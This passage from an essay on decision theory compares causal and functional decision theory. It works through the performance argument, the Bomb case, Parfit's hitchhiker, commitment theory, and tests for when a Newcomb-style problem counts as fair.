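1. Over their lifetimes, agents who follow P_CDT get less expected utility than agents who follow certain other procedures.
2. Agents should follow whichever procedure will get them the most expected utility over their lifetimes.
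3. So agents should not follow P_CDT.
4. If agents should not follow the procedure that goes with a criterion, that criterion is false.
5. So R_CDT is false.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on which situations agents will face. Yudkowsky and Soares write that supporters of all three theories would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that his hopes would depend on her circumstances. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. If a long-dead predictor had filled her boxes and he knew what was in them, he would hope that she follows CDT and takes everything. Still, premise 1 is clearly true in some possible worlds. Premise 2 doesn't specify whether to calculate expected utility causally or evidentially, but Garfinkel doubts that this affects the argument much.

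Premise 4 is needed because the first three steps are only about which procedure to follow. Philosophers call a criterion *self-effacing* if it implies that people should follow, or believe, something else. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that no true criterion is self-effacing.

Derek Parfit argued against this idea in the first part of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined that Satan rules the universe. Satan can't change which theory of rationality is true, but he knows which one is, and he makes sure that believing it has bad effects by its own standard. People would then have good reason to believe some other theory, if they could, but the first would still be true. A defender of the performance argument could limit premise 4 to worlds without such a Satan, but would then have to show that Newcomb's predictor is not like him.

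Utilitarianism is a more familiar example. Its criterion is that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. MacAskill points out that learning this could lead someone to do less good, perhaps because others see her as willing to use people as a means to an end. She might do more good by following rules such as almost never lying. Moral philosophers don't generally treat this as a refutation of utilitarianism, and Garfinkel saw no reason to be harder on CDT. The parallel is fairly close. Some of the utilitarian's difficulty comes from other people reacting to the kind of person she is, as the predictor reacts to Carl, though some comes from having to do impossible sums, which isn't what costs Carl his million.

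One can reply that a moral theory need not benefit the people who follow it, whereas a theory of rational choice is supposed to be about getting what one wants. Yudkowsky and Soares ask us to imagine people hiding decision theory textbooks from their loved ones, for fear that their loved ones will adopt the correct theory and do worse. This is the most persuasive argument for premise 4. But a causal decision theorist can accept that people might have reason to hide the textbook, because it may be right about every choice it discusses even if reading it has bad effects. As Schwarz notes, the standard view in philosophy is that people are sometimes better off irrational.

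Bensinger also attacked the procedure that R_CDT does recommend, nicknamed "son-of-CDT". This is the procedure whose adoption now would have the best effects. Suppose a woman adopts it at 20. She will take one box if the predictor studied her at 21, because adopting the procedure affected that prediction, but she will take both if the predictor studied her at 19, because nothing she did at 20 could affect that one. Bensinger thinks there is no principled reason to treat the two predictors differently. He adds that the procedure earns less than FDT and lacks CDT's main attraction, since, like FDT, it will sometimes have her leave money she can see.

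Garfinkel answered that "earns less" assumes a way of measuring what a procedure earns. If we measure it by the effects of adopting the procedure, son-of-CDT earns the most by definition. Bensinger preferred to compare what agents actually get on average, because the theories disagree about what expected utility is. Garfinkel worried that this would count a lucky gambler as more rational than an unlucky investor.

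The two rely on conflicting principles. Garfinkel's principle, "Don't Make Things Worse", is that it is never rational to do something that will definitely make things worse. An agent who sees both transparent boxes full makes things worse by leaving the $1,000, so by this principle she shouldn't leave it. But before the prediction, she would benefit from becoming someone who leaves it. Any criterion that satisfies Garfinkel's principle is therefore self-effacing, and premise 4 would imply that it is false.

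Garfinkel finds his principle much more intuitive than premise 4. Another participant in the exchange suggested that the intuition behind his principle may not be so precise. "A rational person wouldn't do something that definitely makes things worse" sounds just as obvious, but it is about people, not single acts. If we start from that version, we have a reason against any criterion that tells people to become someone who will knowingly do such things.

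### Bomb

MacAskill's case "Bomb" has higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right costs her $100. Left is free, but she can see that it contains a bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left only if it predicted that she would take Right. It left a note saying that it predicted Right, and it makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. She is the last person in the universe, she is happy, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

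Under CDT and EDT, she should take Right, but under FDT she should take Left, because if her function yielded "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have yielded "Left" too, and there would be no bomb.

A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay asked why a follower of FDT couldn't take Left unless she sees a bomb there. That policy doesn't help if the prediction is about what she will do on seeing a bomb, as it should be in a precise version of the case. She would take Right on seeing a bomb, so the predictor nearly always puts one in Left and she nearly always pays $100.

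To compare the policies, suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing $10 million.

| What she does on seeing a bomb | If the predictor is right | If the predictor is wrong | Expected loss before the prediction | Loss once she sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes Right | Sees a bomb, pays $100 | Sees an empty Left box, takes it for nothing | About $100 | $100 |
| Takes Left | Sees an empty Left box, takes it for nothing | Sees a bomb, burns to death | $10,000,000 ÷ 10^24 = $10^−17 | $10,000,000 |

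Judged before the prediction, the policy of taking Left is better by almost exactly $100. It remains better unless the agent thinks death is worse than losing $10^26. People accept a far greater risk of death than one in a trillion trillion whenever they cross a road. But once the agent can see the bomb, taking Left means certain death and taking Right costs $100.

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls "Guaranteed Payoffs". If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will give her, she should choose the act that gives her the most. CDT and EDT both satisfy this principle, and MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything by saying that a similar principle would hold for near-certainty.

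Supporters of taking Right can accept everything in the expected-loss column. Garfinkel discusses a version with a million-dollar prize and agrees that it could be rational beforehand to take a pill that turns one into a person who sets off the bomb. He still thinks that setting it off would be deeply irrational. The agent wants to live, can walk away, and knows exactly what will happen if she doesn't. Taking Left now won't save anybody $100, since the predictor is dead and the policy's benefits all lie in situations that didn't occur.

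Demski, defending Left, replies that the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who follows FDT's recommendation will do better than someone who doesn't. He compares the complaint about Bomb to that of a gambler who loses a bet with those odds in his favour and then calls it a bad bet. In his view, a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and we should judge agents by how they handle everything that process can produce. As Bomb is described, the process almost never presents a bomb to an agent who takes Left. If somebody simply told an agent, with no predictor involved, that Left was fatal and Right cost $100, FDT would recommend Right.

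But the gambler has already lost, while the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right. Bensinger answers this sort of point by saying that the predictor also forecasts last-minute changes of mind. An agent who changes her mind was always going to take Right, and agents like that nearly always find a bomb. This is true, but it is only about how often such agents find bombs, and she already knows that she has found one.

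MacAskill also doubts that we should judge an agent's choices by the probabilities she had at the start. Suppose a man expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. By his earlier probabilities, avocado is the better choice, but he should obviously order hummus. Demski replies that we should compare policies. Even by the man's earlier probabilities, "order whichever I turn out to like" is better than "order avocado regardless". In ordinary cases, choosing a policy in advance therefore gives the same result as responding to the evidence. The two differ only in cases like Bomb, where what the agent would do on seeing something affects how likely she is to see it.

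Some defenders of FDT add that the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, choosing Left saves the real person $100. Bentham's Bulldog answers that he is conscious and that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. Another reply objects that a simulation noticeably different from him won't predict him well. Even if the agent can't tell, this doesn't clearly favour Left. Under CDT, if death is as bad as losing $10 million, she should take Left only if she thinks the chance that she is the real person is below about 1 in 100,000. An agent who is sure she will take Left will think the chance is that low, because her simulation sees a bomb and the real agent almost never does. An agent who expects to take Right will think the chance is about a half, and will pay the $100.

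### What "doing better" compares

Both sides accept the same figures for Bomb but disagree about which column matters. In Newcomb's problem, too, which theory does better depends on what we compare. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an online essay, lists eight comparisons people could mean when they ask which theory is better, and shows that they don't all favour the same theory.

One way to judge an act is to imagine a miracle that overrides the agent's make-up at the moment of choice. Suppose Erica is about to take one box, and a miracle makes her take both. The prediction was about what she would have done without the miracle, so box B is as likely to be full as before, and she gains $1,000. A miracle that made Chloe take one box would cost her $1,000. This is in effect Chloe's own test, which compares the two acts given the same opportunities.

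Another is to look at actual agents, with no miracles. One-boxers then do better, by an average of $979,000.

The result also depends on when the miracle happens. If it changes Erica's character before the predictor studies her, the prediction changes too.

| What we compare in Newcomb's problem | Which choice does better | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, with her act altered by a miracle | Two boxes | $1,000 |
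| Actual agents who make different choices | One box | $979,000 |
| Agents whose character a miracle sets before the prediction | One box | $979,000 |
| Agents whose programmers build them to choose differently | One box | $979,000 |

The other comparisons are about agents who apply a theory, rather than just choosing what it recommends, and programmers who believe in one. They correspond to the difference between the internal and behavioural readings, and they matter when somebody rewards or punishes the reasoning itself.

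MacAskill found a similar variety of measures in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper alone. They write about what FDT agents get, average results over many repetitions of a problem, and success in a class of fair problems that they admit they can't define. They also praise an agent who does well in possible worlds other than her own. MacAskill thinks this last measure is not compelling, and that CDT and EDT could also do well by it if one chose the right worlds.

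*Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is probably no fact about which decision theory is best, just as there is none about which programming language is best. Once people say exactly what they are comparing, the question is settled. The essay also warns against crediting a theory for recommending impossible choices. "Floating Decision Theory" is like CDT except that it tells anyone who falls off the Empire State Building to float to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but that doesn't make the theory better than CDT. The essay suggests that treating an accurately predicted agent as free to do otherwise is a similar mistake.

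One reader replied that people before modern chemistry had several ways of classifying materials, each useful for some purpose, and might have wrongly concluded that none was best. Decision theory may be at a similarly early stage.

R_CDT can be understood as the normative claim that the first comparison, between acts with everything earlier held fixed, determines whether an act is rational. That claim could be true even though the list includes other comparisons. But earnings can't establish either this claim or FDT's rival criterion, because each side has to decide which earnings count before citing them.

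### Parfit's hitchhiker and commitment

A less gruesome case, also due to Parfit, has much the same structure as Bomb. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver can't enforce this but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether the agent is going to pay. Dying is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The expected losses are:

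- Agents who would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Agents who wouldn't pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Once she reaches the city, she shouldn't pay under CDT, because paying costs $1,000 and has no other effect she cares about. She shouldn't pay under EDT either, because she already knows she is safe. Under FDT she should pay. CDT and EDT agents can foresee this, so they can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them behind.

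A defender of FDT, replying to Bentham's Bulldog, argues that anyone who would pay the driver should accept similar reasoning in Bomb. Many people do think the agent should pay, but some of them may be thinking of gratitude or keeping promises, which the case is supposed to exclude. The odds also differ. Someone who would pay expects to reach the city 99 per cent of the time, so paying is a regular cost of a policy that keeps her alive, whereas someone who would take Left expects never to see a bomb. One could therefore find the first policy easy to live by and the second impossible, although FDT supports both for the same reason.

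MacAskill's alternative is "Global CDT", which applies CDT to characters, dispositions and rules as well as to acts. It implies that the best kind of person to be is one who pays, because being that kind of person causes the driver to stop, but that the best act once in the city is still not to pay. The two judgements are consistent because one is about a kind of person and the other is about an act.

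According to a proposal from July 2026, followers of FDT may never have been doing decision theory, which is about which choices are rational. The proposed name for their subject is "commitment theory", which is about when to make one's future self choose irrationally. Everyone agrees that if the agent can bind herself to pay before she meets the driver, she should. She could make a separate resolution for every such case, or she could resolve now always to do whatever it would have been good to commit herself to. Having made this general resolution, she pays the driver and takes Left in Bomb, without having to believe that either act is rational.

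Several philosophers have defended similar ideas. David Gauthier (1986) held that it can be rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. Edward McClennen (1990) defended "resolute choice", carrying out a plan even when abandoning it would now be better. Christopher Meacham (2010) proposed that one should act as one would have bound oneself to act. On all three views, the later act is rational, so they face the same difficulty as FDT in Bomb. Commitment theory avoids this difficulty because it implies only that the agent should make the commitment.

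This settles what to do in advance, but there was little disagreement about that. Garfinkel meant this by calling R_CDT self-effacing. Most of the remaining dispute continues in different terms, because followers of FDT also believe that paying the driver is rational, and supporters of R_CDT still deny it.

Commitment theory also doesn't always lead to the same acts as FDT. Suppose an agent first hears of commitment theory when the bomb is already in front of her. The predictor ran its simulation long ago, so committing now can't cause the box to be empty, and by R_CDT she has no reason to commit. Under FDT she should still take Left. The proposal's answer is that hardly anyone has been studied closely enough by a predictor before committing for this to matter. That may be true in practice, but it doesn't settle which box the agent in Bomb should take.

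It is also unclear how the commitment works. If it makes taking Right physically impossible, there is no choice left to evaluate. If the agent can still break it, she has to decide whether to, and CDT and FDT will give different answers, just as they did before. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay raises a related problem with comparisons between the two theories, which often assume that a CDT agent can bind himself by deciding to follow FDT but not by resolving to keep one particular promise. If the first is psychologically possible, it is hard to see why the second isn't.

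The July proposal describes the commitment as a psychological change: the agent comes to care about being loyal to her past self. In its version of Bomb, she reaches for the safe box but stops because she would hate herself for taking it. But such an agent no longer wants only to live and save money. If she would rather burn to death than betray her past self, she should take Left according to R_CDT as well.

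## Problems that reward a choice and problems that reward a theory

An experimenter can make one decision theory look better than the rest by paying only the people who use it. Suppose the experimenter pays $10 to people who choose X over Y because X comes first in the alphabet, and nothing to people who choose X for any other reason or choose Y. The alphabetical rule wins this game, but that is no reason to adopt it. Defenders of FDT think Newcomb's problem is different because its predictor ignores people's reasons for choosing. They therefore need a definition of fairness that counts Newcomb's problem as fair and the experimenter's game as unfair.

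### Two definitions

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, which sets out timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT, Yudkowsky (2010) calls a problem action-determined if the agent's act is the only thing about her that affects her payoff. Newcomb's problem isn't action-determined, because the money in box B depends on a forecast of her choice. He therefore defines a wider class, decision-determined problems, in which the payoff may also depend on what the agent would decide and on other people's predictions of it, but not on how she reaches the decision. The decisions that affect the payoff must be in problems she actually faces.

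Yudkowsky and Soares later gave a more informal definition, on which a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". Any theory can lose on unfair problems, they say, since a mind reader could, for example, pay a million dollars only to followers of EDT. They hope that one theory may match or beat all its rivals on fair problems, if somebody can make fairness precise. They had been unable to think of an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

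They justify the definition by appealing to what agents control. One can argue that agents have no say in which decision procedure they implement, but it is much harder to argue that they have no say in which act they choose. This argument is more convincing for a computer program than for a person, who can read about decision theory and change her mind.

### What a payoff can depend on

Let *d* be the function that maps each problem P to the choice *d*(P) an agent would make in it. If she might observe different things in P, *d*(P) is her policy, with one act for each observation. Let *a* be the act she actually performs. We can then order problems by what, besides the state of the world, determines her payoff *u*.

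| The payoff depends on | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Her act | *u*(*a*) | $10 for X, nothing for Y |
| Her policy in this problem | *u*(*a*, *d*(P)) | The transparent boxes |
| Her choice in another problem, Q | *u*(*a*, *d*(Q)) | A fine for anyone who would take the $100 in the cosmic ray problem |
| Her program | *u*(*a*, program) | An empty box B for anyone who runs TDT |

Newcomb's problem belongs in the second row. The player has only one thing to observe, so her policy specifies a single act, and the predictor responds to that policy. What she does can still differ from her policy, as when a miracle makes Erica take both boxes after the prediction.

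Some formal work defines decision problems so that only the first two rows are possible. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) treats the other parties in a problem as "dependants", whose policies are functions of the agent's:

π_j = F_j(π_0)

Here π_0 is the agent's policy, which gives a probability for each act, and F_j is the rule that turns it into the policy of dependant *j*. If the rule returns the policy it receives, the dependant is in effect a copy of the agent. Since the rule's only input is the agent's policy, a dependant can't respond to the agent's program or to what she would do elsewhere.

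We can use Tilda, who looks up all of Carl's choices in a table, to tell whether a problem belongs in the last row. If the payoff would change when she took Carl's place, it depends on his program, because the two make the same choices in every problem. To test for the third row, we can replace Carl with someone who has his policy in this problem but chooses differently in others, and see whether the payoff changes.

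In each problem in the first two rows, any two agents with the same policy for that problem get the same average payoff. This condition is a reasonable first attempt at making Yudkowsky and Soares's definition precise.

### Newcomb's Revenge

When Wolfgang Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers reasoned as EDT recommends. Many of them would have taken one box even if both had been transparent. They reasoned that a person who had committed herself to one-boxing before the prediction would probably find a million dollars in the box. This suggests that we should all commit now, in case we ever meet a predictor. Schwarz objects in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that this argument assumes one-boxers and two-boxers fare differently only in Newcomb's problem.

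His counterexample is a game called Newcomb's Revenge. The player again sees a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box or both. A demon has tried to find out what she would do in the *original* Newcomb's problem, and has left the opaque box empty if she would take one box there, or put $1,000,000 in it if she would take both.

Everyone should take both boxes in this game, because the demon doesn't respond to what anyone does in it. Suppose that Carl plays against Fiona, the FDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, and that the predictor and the demon never make mistakes.

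| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Carl | Takes both, gets $1,000 | Takes both, gets $1,001,000 |
| Fiona | Takes one, gets $1,000,000 | Takes both, gets $1,000 |

A reader asked Schwarz whether a follower of FDT wouldn't commit to taking one box in the original game and two in the Revenge. Schwarz replied that she would take two in the Revenge but still leave with only $1,000, because to get the million she would have to be a two-boxer in the original.

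Schwarz expects friends of FDT to call his game unfair, and he doesn't see why it is any more unfair than Newcomb's. In both games a powerful being gives a million dollars to everyone it believes to have a certain disposition. One being favours the one-boxing disposition and the other favours the two-boxing disposition, and Schwarz finds neither story more far-fetched than the other. (How often each sort of game occurs is a separate matter, which some of his readers took up.)

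Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded a nearly identical case, in which a mind reader gives $1 million to anyone she predicts would two-box in Newcomb's problem. It is unfair by their definition because the payoff depends on behaviour in a different dilemma. Newcomb's Revenge also fails the equal-pay test, because Carl and Fiona make the same choice but receive amounts that differ by a million dollars. In Newcomb's problem, people who make the same choice get the same amount on average. So Schwarz goes too far when he says the two cases look completely analogous.

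But he can grant this difference and ask why it matters. He was discussing whether one would want to be a one-boxer, and someone who misses out on a million dollars is just as badly off if the problem was unfair. The appeal to control doesn't obviously help FDT here either. Fiona has as much control over her actions in Newcomb's problem as she does anywhere else. By the time she meets Schwarz's demon, it is too late for that control to help her, but a two-boxer will say that it is also too late to influence Newcomb's predictor once the boxes are on the table.

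### Where each reading draws the line

On the internal reading, a demon can punish people for their decision theory regardless of what they choose. Suppose it scans people's brains and gives $1 million to everyone except those who calculate causal expected values. Carl gets nothing, while Tilda gets the million even though she would choose as he does in every problem. Evan also gets nothing, because he calculates as Carl does, although he got rich in Newcomb's problem by misreading the labels and taking the wrong box.

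Newcomb's predictor looks impartial next to this demon. It pays Evan, who reasons by CDT, and doesn't pay Dora, who has never heard of CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor punishes two-boxers, not rational agents, and on the internal reading they are right that it doesn't punish CDT. The version of the internal reading matters, though. If computing CDT's function in any way counts as having CDT, then Tilda has it too, and the scanner punishes only one method of computing it.

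Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses a causal model in which a variable *D* represents the decision theory an agent follows and a variable *M* represents her beliefs about how the world works. Together, they determine her act. He judges a theory by the average utility people would get if something like education or public policy made everyone follow it. A problem rewards the theory itself if *D* affects the payoff other than through the agent's choices or other people's predictions of them. For Newcomb's problem, Sjölander rules this out by assuming that the predictor treats any two theories alike if they prescribe the same act. The result then depends on how much a change of theory changes the prediction, and therefore on whether people change theories before or after the prediction is made.

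A model of this kind also helps with a case that looks rigged against CDT but isn't. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a defence of CDT, considers a smoking lesion problem in which the cancer-causing lesion affects the decision rule people use. Suppose the lesion inclines people towards CDT. Causal decision theorists will then get cancer more often than followers of FDT, even though both groups smoke, so the problem seems to fail the equal-pay test. But following CDT doesn't cause the cancer, and converting to another theory would not remove the lesion. The equal-pay test should therefore compare what would happen to an agent if her reasoning changed and her choices stayed the same, rather than averages in a population.

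On the behavioural reading, Carl and Tilda have the same theory, so a demon that pays only one of them isn't rewarding or punishing a theory. Having CDT just means that *d* has a certain pattern, and a demon can punish people for that pattern only by punishing choices they make, or would make, in some problem. A demon that punishes their choices in the problem at hand is doing what Newcomb's predictor does, while one that punishes their choices in other problems is doing what Schwarz's demon does. Even the mind reader who pays only followers of EDT must be one of these two types, because following EDT is nothing more than choosing in a certain way.

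The distinction between rewarding a choice and rewarding a theory therefore has to become a distinction between rewarding what the agent does in the problem she faces and rewarding what she would do in other problems. Newcomb's predictor then also penalizes CDT, because it penalizes two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which is part of CDT's pattern of choices. Newcomb's Revenge likewise penalizes one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which is part of FDT's pattern. The two games differ only in whether the agent is using that part of her theory when she plays.

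On the normative reading, payoffs don't affect whether a theory's standard is correct. This holds even when a brain scanner penalizes calculating as Carl does, or when Newcomb's predictor ensures that acts that meet CDT's standard go with small payoffs. Fairness could still be a rule about which results count as evidence for a standard. But a defender of CDT's criterion already disregards the results of Newcomb's problem because the players found different amounts in box B, a reason that doesn't involve demons or brain scans.

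### Where does one problem end?

The behavioural reading, then, needs a way to tell one problem from the next. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a player faces Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge. She knows this in advance, and the demon in the Revenge responds to what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way. One can count this as two problems or as one problem with two possible observations. If it is one problem, it is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, since only her policy in it matters. With no mistaken predictions, the average payoffs of the two policies that Fiona and Carl followed above are:

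- One box in Newcomb's problem, both in the Revenge: ($1,000,000 + $1,000) ÷ 2 = $500,500
- Both boxes in each: ($1,000 + $1,001,000) ÷ 2 = $501,000

The second policy is the best one available, at least when the coin is fair. If Fiona uses the version of FDT that selects policies, she adopts this policy and does as well as Carl. In Schwarz's original game she can't protect herself this way, because the demon looks at what she would do in an ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she has no reason to consider the demon.

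Functional decision theorists can't always refuse to lump situations together, because their treatment of the transparent boxes depends on it. Carl usually sees an empty box B, and he gets only $1,000 because of what he would have done on seeing the million. If what the agent believes when she chooses is part of the problem, then seeing a full box and seeing an empty one are different problems. Carl's loss then depends on his choice in another problem, just as Fiona's does in Newcomb's Revenge. Yudkowsky's requirement that the agent actually face the problem makes this harder for them, since Carl hardly ever faces a full box. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue for choosing policies instead of single acts, but they have to assume a given list of possible observations.

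A principled way to draw up the list may be to say that a problem includes every situation that some player could reach from the same starting point. Players who would leave the $1,000 behind do see the million in the transparent boxes, but nobody who plays Newcomb's Revenge ever gets to play the original game. This rule gives functional decision theorists the verdicts they want, and it fits Demski's view that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it.

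It also gives great weight to remote possibilities. Suppose that Schwarz's demon lets one player in a billion play the original game and pays the others according to what they would have done in that game. The two situations now belong to one problem. If Fiona knows about the change, she will two-box in both and almost certainly leave with $1,001,000. This tiny change turns a problem that was unfair to her into one that she wins.

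### Playing against one's own copy

Even if everyone agreed where each problem ended, some strange games would pass the equal-pay test. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one in a footnote. Somebody has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses because her copy makes the same choice she does, but Carl might win. The game still passes the test because players who make the same choice get the same result. If the copy picks X, anyone who picks X loses and anyone who picks Y wins.

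The same construction works against any theory that prescribes a definite act. The problem includes a copy of one of the theory's followers and rewards everyone who chooses differently from the copy. The follower chooses as the copy does and never gets the reward, while a follower of some rival theory does. So no such theory can match all its rivals in every problem that passes the equal-pay test. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a general-purpose theory is possible, fairness must require more than passing that test.

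The forum post *Problematic Problems for TDT* gives two versions that look more like Newcomb's problem. In the first, the predictor announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this game, and that it put $1,000,000 in box B only if the simulated agent took one box. A TDT agent sees that its decision and the simulation's must match, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent works out that the simulation took one box, so it takes both and gets $1,001,000.

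The second version has ten boxes, and a player may open only one. The predictor puts the million in the box that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to choose, and picks the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. The TDT agent's best strategy is to choose at random, which gives it a 10 per cent chance of getting the million. Everyone else can work this out and open box 1. Adding more boxes can make the TDT agent's chance arbitrarily small.

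Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result in the game "act differently from Fiona" with Carl's result in the game "act differently from Carl". Both lose, so neither theory looks worse. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to find the matching game in general, and a causal decision theorist could ask for the same kind of comparison. If Newcomb's problem puts two-boxers at a disadvantage, perhaps the matching game for one-boxers is Newcomb's Revenge.

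One reader of *Problematic Problems for TDT* described a variation from a follow-up post that needs no such adjustment, because it already treats the two theories symmetrically. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills box B only if the simulated agent takes one box. The average payoff for followers of each theory depends on what followers of the other do.

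| | Followers of the other theory take one box | Followers of the other theory take both |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of this theory take one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Followers of this theory take both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT agents take one box and average $500,000, while CDT agents take both and average $501,000. But the table also shows that a group gets $499,000 more by taking one box than by taking both, whatever the other group does. CDT agents come out ahead only because TDT agents' one-boxing fills the box half the time for everybody. Another reader said that the CDT agent makes a stupid mistake that happens to hurt it less than it hurts TDT. A causal decision theorist would reject the word "mistake", but the example shows that an agent can earn more than a rival in the same game without having the policy that earns the most.

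Some readers objected to the first version because TDT agents don't face the same problem as everybody else, since only they can't tell whether they are the simulation. The notation for dependants supports this objection. The copy's policy always equals Fiona's but stays the same whatever Carl does, so the rule F is different for the two players, although they see the same boxes and hear the same instructions. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on each player's policy by the same rule. A stricter definition of fairness could require F to be the same for every player, which would exclude the copy games and keep Newcomb's problem.

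Applying the stricter definition requires knowing which agents count as copies of each other. The same readers discussed two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, whose code is identical except for a line that gives the program's name and has no effect when it runs. If the predictor announces that it simulated Alice, Bob can see that he isn't the simulation and take both boxes, while Alice has to take one. But in a prisoner's dilemma against Alice, Bob should ignore the difference in names, or they will both defect. So two agents who reason alike can face different problems in the same setup, and which problem Bob faces depends on whether he can safely treat his name as distinguishing him from Alice.

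### An agent that can simulate its predictor

The stricter definition has difficulty with predictors that are weaker than the agent. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's whole program and find out what is in box B, so it regards the contents as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can't run the agent's program, but it can reason about it in outline, so it foresees this and leaves the box empty. A weaker agent that couldn't check would have taken one box and got the million.

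In *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, a forum post, the agent and the predictor each search for mathematical proofs about the other. One uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and has time for a very long search. The other can search only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is reliable.

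1. Suppose the agent has the strong axioms and the predictor has the time. The agent can't retrace the predictor's search, but it has a short proof that the predictor will expect one-boxing if and only if the agent does take one box. It deduces that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and takes it. The predictor finds a proof that it will, and fills the box.
2. Now suppose the agent has the time and the predictor has the strong axioms. The agent can retrace the predictor's search. If box B is full, it finds a proof that taking both pays $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it finds a proof that taking both pays $1,000 and no proof that it could get more. It takes both in either case. The predictor can prove this quickly, so it leaves the box empty.

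A commenter on the post notes that the agent in the second case doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and that one could therefore argue it is right to take both.

The second set-up fails the equal-pay test, because the predictor also leaves the box empty when it can't prove anything about the agent. One agent might take one box because its program consists of that single instruction, while another takes one box after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. The first gets a million dollars and the second gets nothing. They made the same choice, so the difference comes from how easy their programs are to understand.

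Real predictors have limits too, which makes it hard to set the problem aside as unfair. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time may be wrong more often about people who deliberate for a long time. If so, an ordinary Newcomb's problem also fails the test. One possible fix is to let the predictor learn from a long record of the agent's past choices. It might then predict her equally well however she reasons.

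We could also treat what the agent computes about the predictor as an observation. Drescher's problem then becomes the transparent boxes problem, except that the agent learns what is in box B by calculating instead of looking. The predictor is responding to the agent's policy of taking both boxes whatever it learns, which is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard. An agent that chose its policy before doing the calculation could commit to ignoring the result. But this approach requires a clear division between what an agent observes and how it reasons, which may not exist for a program that learns about the world by computing.

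A game that Soares and Fallenstein discuss raises the same question without boxes. A person and a program that can fully simulate him each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person has heard that the program is a very good predictor, so he writes 9. The program foresees this and writes 1, which is the best reply. The payoffs depend only on the two numbers, so in that sense the game is fair. But the person would not have dared to write 9 against an opponent that couldn't predict him. He has taken advantage of the program's policy if foreseeing the 9 counts as an observation, or of how the program thinks if it counts as reasoning.

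### Was Newcomb's problem ever fair?

Strictly speaking, Nozick's own version of Newcomb's problem fails the equal-pay test. He stipulated in a footnote that if the predictor expects the player to randomise, for instance by tossing a coin, it leaves box B empty. Suppose a player decides to take one box if the next thing she sees is blue, and the predictor knows that it will be. She is as certain to take one box as Erica is, but she gets nothing, because the predictor leaves box B empty in response to how she decides. Dropping the footnote fixes this.

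Joyce and Gallow's Chloe both complain that one-boxers get better options than two-boxers. This complaint is harder to answer. It assumes that fairness requires giving everyone the same options, whereas the equal-pay test requires only that people who choose alike get the same payoff. Newcomb's problem can pass the equal-pay test, but it can't give everyone the same options. If fairness means equal options, only the problems in the first row of the table, Yudkowsky's action-determined problems, are sure to be fair.

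Causal and functional decision theorists can agree that a contest is fair only if everyone faces the same problem, but they disagree about what makes the problem the same. Causal decision theorists require that the same sums be in the boxes, while functional decision theorists require that the predictor respond to every player by the same rule. An agent who follows either theory holds that same thing fixed when she compares her options, so each theory does well in the problems its supporters consider fair. If only the act matters, nobody with accurate beliefs can improve on choosing the act with the best effects. If the policy matters too, and the predictor follows the same rule for everyone, nobody can improve on choosing the best policy.

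One might make Joyce's complaint more specific by calling a predictor unfair if it penalises the act with the better effects, as Newcomb's predictor does. If the predictor instead filled box B only for people it expected to take both boxes, followers of CDT, EDT and FDT would all take both and get rich, and we would learn nothing from the game about which theory is better. To make CDT agents poorer than FDT agents by predicting what they will do, a predictor has to attach the smaller payoff to an act that CDT recommends. If that alone makes a problem unfair, no problem of this kind could count against CDT, however badly its followers did.

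## Opponents who exploit what an agent would choose

Causal decision theorists say that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem get as much as they can, given the money already in the boxes. This defence would be harder to accept if Carl, who follows CDT, handed over money he could have kept. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that leads him to do this. The seller designs the offer around his theory and gains what he loses, which gives her a motive that Newcomb's predictor lacks.

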